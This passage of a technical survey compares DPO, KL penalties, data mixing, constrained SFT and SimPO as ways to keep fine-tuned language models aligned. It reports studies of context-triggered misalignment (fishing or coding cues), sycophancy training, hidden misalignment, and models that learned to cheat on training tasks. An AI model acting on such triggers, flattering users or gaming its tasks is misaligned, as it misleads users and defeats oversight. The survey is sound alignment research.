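Both studies measured general alignment with ordinary questions, but a fine-tuned model can pass these and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its task data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were for other dishes and safe to eat. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored as well on TruthfulQA as before. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Asking how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry" produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

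The safe recipes had taught the model to behave well only in certain contexts, much as corrections about capital cities might teach a model to be honest only about geography. DPO pairs could leave the same gap if none of their prompts resemble the task data. A model trained on harmful medical advice might give a safe answer to a plain question about making money but recommend fraud to someone who wants to make money from a clinic. Dubiński and colleagues used only SFT, and neither Azarbal's team nor Kolář reports testing DPO with cues of this kind. For a coding model, a developer could check for this gap by repeating the usual alignment questions with an instruction to answer inside a piece of code, and could add prompts in that format to the pairs.

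More recent work has improved on some of the methods in these experiments but has not settled how DPO compares. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting* introduces an extra adapter that the developer uses during task training and discards before deployment. Across nine setups and five model families, this gave better trade-offs than four other methods, which included a KL penalty but not DPO, although the confidence intervals were wide. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites tests of several other defences, including KL penalties and automatically selected safe data, none of which kept the narrow behaviour intact while fully preventing the broader misalignment.

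## Whether the rejected answers or the reference model do the work

Unlike mixed fine-tuning, DPO uses rejected answers and measures change from a reference model. In Azarbal and colleagues' medical experiment, DPO gave a better trade-off than mixing, but so did a KL penalty, which uses a reference model and no rejected answers. Kolář credits the rejected answers, because SFT without them failed. The table sorts the main methods by these two features.

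| | No reference model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No rejected answers | SFT, mixed fine-tuning | KL penalty, constrained SFT |
| Rejected answers | ORPO, SimPO | DPO |

Constrained SFT is ordinary training on task data, except that it weakens the update for any token whose probability has already risen well above the reference model's. SimPO compares a chosen and a rejected answer by their average log-probability per token.

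### How a KL penalty holds a model in place

With $T$ for the task data and $A$ for the alignment data, the loss with a KL penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(T) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in A} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

At each position in an alignment text, both models read the same preceding tokens, and the penalty compares their probabilities for every possible next token. Cross-entropy depends on only one of those probabilities. Suppose a user calls Sydney the capital, and the models can begin their reply in three ways:

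| First word | Reference model | After narrow fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Actually | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.35 |

If the alignment answer begins with "No", the cross-entropy at this position is 0.51 in both columns. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.58 because the model has become seven times as likely to agree with the user.

The two losses also differ before any damage occurs. SFT immediately raises the probability of "No" from 0.60 towards 1, even though the original model was behaving well. The KL penalty has no gradient while the model matches the reference, and it pulls the model back only once it drifts.

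A KL penalty uses the alignment text only to compare the model with the reference model, and doesn't train the model to imitate that text. Mediocre chosen answers therefore do less harm than they would under SFT. This may be why the penalty did well with Azarbal's preference data while mixing did not.

SFT comes closer to a KL penalty when the original model writes the answers. Averaged over all the answers it might give,

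$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = D_{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

The direction of the divergence is reversed, but the minimum is the same. However, if training makes many passes over data with only one sampled answer per prompt, the model can memorise those answers instead of matching the distribution.

### Why DPO does not limit the divergence

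Although DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, its loss compares the model with the reference only on the two answers in each pair. In this invented example, two models have the same DPO loss but have drifted by very different amounts:

| | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Sydney (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Another good correction | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
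| Melbourne | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| DPO loss, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.21 | 3.23 |

Both models make the chosen answer 15 times as likely as the rejected one, so their DPO losses are equal and would stay equal if $\beta$ were raised. A KL penalty on this prompt would be large for Model B, which says Melbourne four times out of five. A developer who wants both the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and a real limit on drift from the reference model has to add a KL penalty to DPO.

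### Keeping bad medical advice narrow

More than one experiment supports the KL penalty's advantage over mixing. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, independently tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

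They first mixed in good advice from other fields. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting it further, to 1:12, removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Turner and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each medical example into a parallel one from another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They computed the KL penalty on both answers. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. SFT on the same texts would have taught the model to give bad financial advice as well.

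When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training, the narrowly misaligned models became broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment fitted the medical data better than narrow misalignment, and with a smaller change to the weights, so without the penalty, training moved towards it.

A weak penalty could also hide misalignment. Some models trained with a weaker penalty (a lower $\lambda$) gave no misaligned answers until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Models trained with a stronger penalty gave none even then. Turner and colleagues did not try DPO, so their work shows that a reference model can be enough, but not whether rejected answers would have added anything.

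### Why mixing works in some experiments

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* seems to point the other way. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They compared a KL penalty with adding about 270 ordinary helpful answers (5% more data) to the training set. They selected these answers either at random or by how much less likely misaligned models were to produce them than the aligned model was. The table averages results across the four datasets.

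| Protection | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the task's own field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Random helpful answers | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected helpful answers | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The selected answers prevented the most general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact, while the KL penalty nearly halved the narrow behaviour. The penalty also kept the model from learning a harmless task, in which Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of addition and multiplication, so that 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this task, and the model with the penalty stayed at zero. But the penalty raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 44.6%.

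The choice of prompts for the penalty explains much of this. Azarbal's and Turner's teams computed it on prompts outside the task, but Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the task data. A model cannot learn that "+" means multiplication without changing its answers to the task prompts, and the penalty discouraged every such change. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.03 on the medical data restored the narrow behaviour, from 35.8% to 52.5%, but also raised general misalignment from 1.6% to 10.3%. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against a KL penalty on separate alignment prompts.

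The success of mixing is harder to reconcile with the other two studies. The added data differed, since Azarbal's chosen answers were sometimes poor and Kaczér's helpful answers covered many subjects. The standards also differed. Kaczér and colleagues counted answers as misaligned only if they scored below 30 for alignment, while Azarbal and colleagues used a cutoff of 80 and Turner's team aimed for no misalignment at all. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, mixing in 5% random helpful answers still left 11.3% of general answers misaligned after the medical training, which Turner's team would have counted as a failure. Mixing in selected answers left 7.9% misaligned, and the KL penalty left 2.5%.

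*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines this disagreement on the same two Qwen models. No single property of the added data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, because the standard questions are short and lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment. A model with a low misalignment rate after mixing may also still misbehave on prompts that resemble the task, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

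The best form of mixing also used information about bad behaviour. Its loss was plain cross-entropy, but it used misaligned models to select the examples, so it compared good and bad behaviour during selection rather than in the loss. On the 7B model, this left less than half as much misalignment as selecting examples at random.

### Constrained SFT and the missing contrast

Constrained SFT needs no alignment data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed it after finding that refusals depend mainly on an answer's first few tokens. It multiplies the usual SFT gradient for each token of a task answer by

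$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Each token's weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely than under the reference model. The value of $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, its weight falls to 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ but only to 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The opening of an answer therefore stays close to the reference model's, while the rest can change.

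The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat (here, the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded) and the task score where there was one.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, constrained SFT | Task score, SFT | Task score, constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
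| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

A reference model can thus protect refusals without any rejected answers, usually with only slightly worse task performance. But the method assumes that the opening tokens decide whether an answer is harmful, so it would probably do little to prevent an answer that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) relaxes the assumption about where the important tokens appear. It compares an aligned model with its base model to find 50 tokens that matter most for safety, and constrains those during fine-tuning.

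An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, compare the gradients of DPO and constrained SFT. Both have a weight that depends on the reference model, but only DPO also subtracts the gradient of a rejected answer. They argue that without this contrast the weight is too weak a signal, so developers have to tune $\beta_t$ by hand.

Their alternative, Dual-Reference SFT, adds a second reference model deliberately trained on harmful data. If this model assigns a task token a much higher probability than the aligned model does, the token is probably harmful, and the method shrinks the update. For example, if the harmful model assigns a probability of 0.1 and the aligned model 0.001, the update falls to about 2% of its normal size.

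Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 25.2% after fine-tuning on harmful examples with constrained SFT, and 2.1% with the new method. The gains were less consistent when models were fine-tuned on harmless dialogue summaries. Using the new method instead of constrained SFT lowered the rate from 20.0% to 2.1% for Llama, but only from 15.8% to 13.6% for Gemma-3-4B and from 15.4% to 14.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 20.0% is far above the 3.2% that Qi, Panda and colleagues reported for constrained SFT with the same model and kind of data, so constrained SFT may be sensitive to details of the setup.

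Dual-Reference SFT does not fully restore DPO's contrast. Its weight can shrink to zero but never becomes negative, so training skips harmful tokens without making them less likely. An and colleagues show that an example of bad behaviour can help identify what a model should not learn, but not that making bad answers less likely helps.

### Contrast without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model from DPO and changed two other things. Their loss for a pair is

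$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ are the answers' lengths in tokens and $\gamma$ is a lead that the chosen answer should reach. They recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5.

DPO compares the model's preference for the chosen answer with the reference model's, while SimPO uses only the model's own preference. At the start of training, the Canberra answer had a log-probability of −20 and the Sydney answer −18. DPO initially gives this pair half its maximum weight, as it does every pair. If each answer has seven tokens, SimPO with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives it 83% of the maximum, because the wrong answer is more likely. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability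 in only about half of the training pairs.

On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO gave a base version of Mistral-7B a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. SimPO has no reference model, but that cannot be the whole reason for its higher score, because ORPO has none either and scored 14.7%. CPO, which also has no reference model and adds an SFT term, scored 9.8%. Meng and colleagues found that dividing an answer's log-probability by its length was crucial to SimPO's performance.

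Models trained with SimPO stayed close to their starting point even without a KL term. The SimPO paper attributes this to a low learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. A developer who adds a few hundred preference pairs to a narrow task and trains at that task's learning rate lacks both the low rate and the varied data.

SimPO also poses a risk to honesty. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives its gradient and points out that it keeps raising the chosen answer's probability after that answer has overtaken the rejected one, whether or not the answer has any factual basis. The paper argues that this makes models overconfident. The derivation shows that the gradient pushes in that direction, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in a trained model.

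Most evidence about preference losses without a reference model comes from general conversation or from training on alignment data alone. ORPO, for example, improved refusals in Nguyen's experiments and resistance to invented code in Erfanian's. None of the narrow fine-tuning studies discussed so far tested whether such a loss protects alignment.

### Which model serves as the reference

A KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does. Suppose the original model agrees about Sydney 5% of the time and a fine-tuned one 60% of the time. If the original is the reference, the fine-tuned model starts with a penalty of 1.14, which falls to zero as its rate returns to 5%. If the fine-tuned model is the reference, the penalty starts at zero and would rise to 0.70 as the rate returned to 5%.

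DPO depends less on the choice of reference model, because the reference affects how much weight each preference pair gets, but not the direction of its update. DPO can therefore move a model away from a damaged reference. But even the ideal DPO solution only reweights the reference model's distribution, so faults that the pairs do not cover would remain.

One researcher's series of blog posts illustrates the difficulty, though it is an informal study of one model and the evaluation questions partly overlap with the training questions. In *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the author fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering answers, then repaired it with DPO on 3,074 pairs, using the sycophantic model as the reference. *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It* repeats the repair with SimPO. *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model* tries IPO, which keeps the sycophantic reference but replaces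 DPO's loss with a squared error around a target gap.

| Model | Overall sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned when challenged | Accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| After sycophancy training | 0.467 | 60.0% | Not given |
| Repaired with DPO | 0.268 | 26.4% | 57.7% |
| Repaired with SimPO | 0.176 | 10.4% | 55.8% |
| Repaired with IPO | 0.281 | 25.7% | 46.6% |

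DPO brought sycophancy almost back to its original level, but traces of the damage remained. A simple classifier that predicted sycophancy from the damaged model's activations scored 0.677 on the repaired model and 0.611 on the original, where 0.5 is chance. With further sycophancy training, the repaired model became sycophantic again within 5 steps, while the original took more than 50 to reach the same level.

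SimPO reduced sycophancy further, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The author at first suspected that the damaged reference model had limited DPO's effect. But the classifier also failed on the IPO model, which was trained with the damaged reference. The author therefore withdrew the simple version of the hypothesis and gave more weight to the shape of the loss.

IPO also shows that a reference model may do little to restrain training on pairs. The target gap between chosen and rejected answers was 5, but the gap reached 35, and the log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −154 to −256.

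Even the comparison between DPO and SimPO cannot isolate the reference model's effect, because SimPO also divides each answer's log-probability by its length, adds a target margin and uses a much larger $\beta$. The training settings differed too. The author trained SimPO for three passes at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, chosen after three trial runs, but trained DPO for one pass at $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The missing test is DPO with the same pairs and settings, but with the original Qwen3-8B as the reference.

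### An experiment that would separate the causes

A fair test would change one feature at a time. Four losses of the form $-\log \sigma(\beta s)$ would do this, with $s$ as follows:

| | No reference model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer only | $\log p_\theta(y_c)$ | $\log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}$ |
| Chosen and rejected answers | $\log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_\theta(y_r)}$ | $\log \frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$ |

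The top-left loss is close to ordinary SFT while the chosen answer is still unlikely, and the bottom-right loss is DPO. Each training run would start from the same aligned model and add one of the losses to training on the same task data. The original model would write the chosen answers, so that poor examples would not weaken SFT. The rejected answers would be real failures from a copy of the model fine-tuned on the task data alone.

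If the rejected answers are responsible for preserving alignment, both losses in the bottom row should preserve it better than those above them, at equal task performance. If the reference model is responsible, both losses in the right-hand column should do better than those to their left. If only DPO does well, the combination of rejected answers and a reference model matters. The comparison would need a range of weights for each loss, several random seeds, and tests for over-refusal and for misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the task.

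The experiment should include a KL penalty on the same alignment prompts as a fifth condition, because the penalty uses the reference model's whole distribution, while the four losses use at most two of its probabilities. The penalty could outperform all four losses even if the right-hand column showed no advantage. The researchers could then measure the effect of a damaged reference by starting from a damaged model and running DPO and the KL penalty twice each, changing only the reference from the damaged model to the original.

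## Alignment training as a separate stage after fine-tuning

A developer can finish the narrow fine-tuning first and then train on the alignment pairs, instead of training on task data and pairs together. Each stage can then have its own learning rate, which helps because DPO usually needs a much lower rate than SFT. The developer can also test the fine-tuned model and use the answers it now gets wrong as the rejected answers in the pairs. If somebody else did the fine-tuning, the developer can only add alignment training afterwards.

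A separate alignment stage does not protect the model's alignment while it learns the task, so it has to repair damage afterwards. It can also make the model forget part of the task, which led Fernando and colleagues to train on both stages' losses together.

### Why developers run SFT before DPO

OpenAI also recommends SFT before DPO in its fine-tuning guide, but for a different purpose. The developer first runs SFT on some or all of the preferred answers, then runs DPO on the preference pairs. Both stages teach the same behaviour, such as a suitable tone in chat messages, and SFT gives DPO a good starting point. By contrast, a developer who fine-tunes a model on medical questions and then trains it on refusals has two separate goals, and the medical stage does not prepare the model for the refusals. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users, but the advice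 can also apply to open models.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested SFT and DPO separately and in sequence by training a small "prefix", a removable add-on for a language model, to make the model's text less toxic. SFT alone kept the text fluent but about as toxic as before, and the model still preferred the safe continuation to the unsafe one only about half the time. DPO alone lowered toxicity but made the text much less fluent. SFT followed by DPO produced fluent text with low toxicity.

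*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training agents, recommends a short SFT stage, then DPO for safety and tone, and then the main training stage, reinforcement learning on the task. The guide's reasoning is that a model not aligned beforehand would learn to sacrifice politeness or a safety rule for a slightly higher completion rate. This order works only if the alignment survives the last stage, and Qi and colleagues found that assistants lost some of their alignment when fine-tuned on benign data.

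### How much a later stage changes

Later training need not completely erase the effects of an earlier stage. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a model went through two rounds of DPO on HH-RLHF, first on harmlessness and then on helpfulness. The average margin on the harmlessness pairs fell from 0.925 to 0.707 during the second round, so about three quarters of it remained. After the harmlessness round, the model had moved towards the more helpful answer in only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs, and the second round raised this to 57.8%. A harmlessness stage after narrow fine-tuning could likewise make a model less useful at its task.

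A DPO stage can also weaken refusals if its preference pairs reward something other than refusing. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model were trained with SFT and then with DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Refusal rates on harmful prompts fell by 9.1 points in one version and by 6.8 points in the other, whose pretraining included safety data near the end.

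The results are more encouraging for general abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models, the largest with 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data, then looked for declines on 28 benchmarks of knowledge, behaviour and instruction following. SFT caused the largest declines, DPO alone caused smaller ones, and DPO after SFT partly reversed the declines from SFT. But the DPO stage used 126,000 preference pairs while SFT used 60,000 examples, so the extra data may have contributed to the recovery. Refusals are also only a small part of the average score, so the average could improve even if refusals got worse.

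### DPO and replay in three professional fields

In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) tested DPO as a second stage to preserve refusals and truthfulness. The study covers three models (TinyLlama 1B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) and three fields (healthcare, law and finance). Paramkusham used both clean task data and a version with misleading statements and some wrong labels. With four training methods and three random seeds, the study had 216 runs.

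The first method was ordinary fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter. The second continued training that adapter with one pass of DPO over 5,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, with $\beta = 0.1$. The third, called replay, started again from the original model and used cross-entropy on task data mixed with up to 5,000 chosen answers from HH-RLHF, so it was mixed fine-tuning rather than a later stage. The fourth trained a separate "safety" adapter on 10,000 chosen answers and added it to the task adapter at half strength.

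Paramkusham measured the attack success rate by giving each model 200 harmful requests and counting the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase near the beginning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this rate by only 0.033 on average in the two models that normally refuse. The largest rise was in Gemma after healthcare training, from 0.015 to 0.118. TinyLlama had refused none of the requests before fine-tuning. TruthfulQA scores fell by 0.056 to 0.069 for Gemma in healthcare and finance, but rose by about 0.02 for Llama in law and finance. The misleading task data made no consistent difference.

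The next table shows how the other three methods changed the results compared with ordinary fine-tuning. "Aligned models" means Gemma and Llama.

| Method | Attack success, aligned models | Attack success, TinyLlama | TruthfulQA, aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO after fine-tuning | −0.001 | +0.005 | −0.002 |
| Replay | +0.096 | −0.053 | −0.005 |
| Adding a safety adapter | +0.013 | −0.041 | −0.019 |

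The training logs show that DPO learned almost nothing. Its loss stayed near 0.693, the value for a margin of zero, and the model ranked 51.5% of the pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. Training that hardly changes a model will leave its refusals mostly as they were, so although DPO seems to be the safest choice here, the result is not evidence that it protects alignment.

Paramkusham attributes the failure to the small number of pairs, the single pass, the low learning rate and the use of all of HH-RLHF instead of its harmlessness section. The reference model was also the original, whereas training began from the fine-tuned one. These explanations seem incomplete. Razin and colleagues changed refusal rates drastically with about 370 pairs at the same learning rate, although with different models and pairs. The average margin was only about −0.0001, which with $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds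 to a log-probability difference of 0.001, suspiciously small for a comparison of a fine-tuned model with the original over whole answers. A software fault that switched off the task adapter during DPO could produce logs like these.

### Why replay made refusals worse

Replay's poor result is weak evidence against cross-entropy, because the chosen answers were unsuitable alignment data. Paramkusham showed this by adding the safety adapter to the original models without a task adapter. Gemma's attack success rate rose from 0.015 to 0.245 and Llama's from 0.085 to 0.105, while TinyLlama's fell from 1.000 to 0.880. Most chosen answers in HH-RLHF are helpful replies rather than refusals. Imitating them can teach a few refusals to a model that has none, but it can also make a model that already refuses almost everything harmful refuse less often.

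Replay also trained on more legal and financial examples (about 65,000 and 61,500) than ordinary fine-tuning, which used 15,000 in each field. This difference cannot explain the worst result, a rise of 0.447 for Gemma on clean healthcare data, because both methods used the same 9,502 healthcare examples. Chosen answers made up 30% of the replay data in healthcare but only about 7% in the other two fields, which also suggests that they caused much of the harm. But the results were erratic. Gemma's three replay runs on clean financial data ended with rates of 0.020, 0.150 and 0.695.

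The first version of the paper, from August 2026, contained a scoring error that Paramkusham corrected in September. The program that looked for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" matched only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones. The correction lowered Llama's attack success rate after legal training from 0.702 to 0.102. The corrected figures still count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the answer is confused or off the subject.

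The revision also changed how Paramkusham combined the adapters. A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by a product $BA$ of two smaller matrices. If $d$ marks the task adapter, $s$ the safety adapter and $\lambda$ the safety adapter's strength, the intended change, leaving out scaling constants, is $B_d A_d + \lambda B_s A_s$. The first version added the smaller matrices before multiplying them:

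$$(B_d + \lambda B_s)(A_d + \lambda A_s) = B_d A_d + \lambda^2 B_s A_s + \lambda\,(B_d A_s + B_s A_d)$$

This weakens the safety adapter by scaling it by $\lambda^2 = 0.25$ instead of $\lambda = 0.5$, and introduces two products that neither adapter learned. The earlier method raised the aligned models' attack success rate by 0.091, compared with 0.013 for the correct sum. Merging existing adapters takes only seconds, but a developer has to test the merged model because good adapters can combine badly.

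### A large margin without refusals

DPO can also fail when its training metrics look excellent. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to teach refusals to small Brazilian Portuguese models. One attempt used refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own harmful replies as the rejected answers. After 153 steps with $\beta = 0.1$, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

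The logs help explain this. The chosen answers contributed 0.85 to the margin, so their log-probability had risen by about 8.5, making a typical one about 5,000 times as likely as before. But a refusal that starts with a probability of one in a billion is still extremely rare after such an increase. The margin measures changes in the probabilities of two fixed texts, not what the model is most likely to write for a user. In free generation, the first token largely determines whether the model refuses, and the compliant opening was still far more likely.

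Menezes and colleagues succeeded with SFT instead. They trained a newer version of the model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. It then refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1–3%, and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The model and data had both changed, so the comparison is not matched. The original model also had almost no refusal behaviour to restore, while an assistant damaged by narrow fine-tuning usually keeps some. For a model that has lost nearly all of it, the result is a reason to run SFT on refusals before DPO, for much the same purpose as in OpenAI's advice.

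### Restoring safety in damaged models

DPO did better in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied models with more safety training to recover. Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned six versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it to be unsafe, then tried to realign them with DPO, ORPO or one of four forms of SFT, which used the same loss but trained different kinds of adapter. The main comparison used 950 examples from safe-rlhf, 50 from each of 19 categories of harm.

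Three judge models voted on whether each answer to 1,900 unsafe questions was unsafe. On Llama, DPO reduced the share of unsafe answers the most for four of the six damaged versions. On some of the less damaged versions, methods other than DPO increased the share.

The unsafe fine-tuning had done little damage to most of the Gemma versions, and further safety training with ORPO and two of the SFT methods made some of these models less safe. On the one Gemma version with serious damage, DPO, ORPO and the same two SFT methods each repaired only part of the damage. A developer should measure the damage before adding a second stage, because it may make a robust model less safe.

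DPO also reduced general ability the most, which Zhang, Li and colleagues measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense. Llama's average score fell noticeably after DPO, while Gemma's remained stable. When they used 500 examples from HH-RLHF instead of safe-rlhf, SFT with a LoRA adapter also lowered one Llama version's score, from 77.52 to 55.78, apparently because the model became worse at following instructions. HH-RLHF restored less safety than safe-rlhf did, which fits Paramkusham's finding that it is weak alignment data. However, the safe-rlhf set was almost twice as large and covered more kinds of harm, so the quality of the answers may not fully explain the difference.

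Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that DPO generalised better because SFT and ORPO taught the model the wording of the safe answers, while DPO taught it what made them safer than the alternatives. The experiment does not isolate this cause. They used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for DPO and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for SFT, with five passes over the data. The DPO rate is 60 times the usual one for training a whole model, although adapters tolerate higher rates. Such strong training could explain both the better recovery and the loss of ability. DPO's reference model was the damaged model, so the loss did not pull the answers back towards the original assistant's.

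Milder damage may be easier to undo. For example, Kolář used DPO to return every damaged checkpoint to its original alignment score. Repeated damage seems harder to undo. Zhang, Li and colleagues put Llama through five rounds of unsafe fine-tuning, each followed by repair with ORPO, and the share of unsafe answers after each repair tended to rise. General ability also declined modestly.

### Bad behaviour that remains in familiar contexts

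Misbehaviour that appears only on prompts resembling the harmful data can also survive later alignment training. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They looked for it in models trained on their mixtures of insecure code and good conversations, and in models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The conversation prompts came from the helpfulness section of HH-RLHF, but GPT-4.1 wrote new answers in place of the dataset's mediocre chosen ones.

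They tested the models on eight of Betley's questions, with 100 answers per question and three training seeds. They then repeated the test, instructing the models to put each answer in a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Training | Standard questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mixture, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
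| GPT-4o | Mixture, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixture, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | 0.1% | 0.41% |

Models trained on mixed data still gave some misaligned answers with the coding instruction, even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. Later training left much less misalignment. The remaining rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, mostly on two of the eight questions, so the exact rate is uncertain. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction.

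These figures suggest that a separate stage may remove more hidden misbehaviour than mixing does, at least with plenty of good data. But the experiments were not a controlled test of the order, and the result may not hold for a developer with a few hundred alignment examples rather than 10,000. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern after later training when they used GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, and when they took the good prompts from Alpaca.

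Their explanation is that harmful fine-tuning both shifts the model's general behaviour and teaches it responses tied to particular features of the data, such as code templates. Good conversations counteract the general shift but may not erase the responses tied to code. When a coding instruction triggers those responses, the bad behaviour is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment and can include harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

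It is unknown whether DPO leaves the same fault, because all of these experiments used SFT. Dubiński and colleagues had the poisoned fish recipes generated in pairs, with a safe "chosen" recipe and a dangerous "rejected" one, but did not run DPO on them, so that test would be fairly easy. The closest evidence is an experiment they cite, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used RLHF to repair models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. RLHF, like DPO, learns from comparisons between answers, so comparisons alone do not prevent the problem.

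Such failures are especially hard to find in a model that somebody else fine-tuned, because the developer may not know what was in the earlier training data and so cannot tell which contexts to test.
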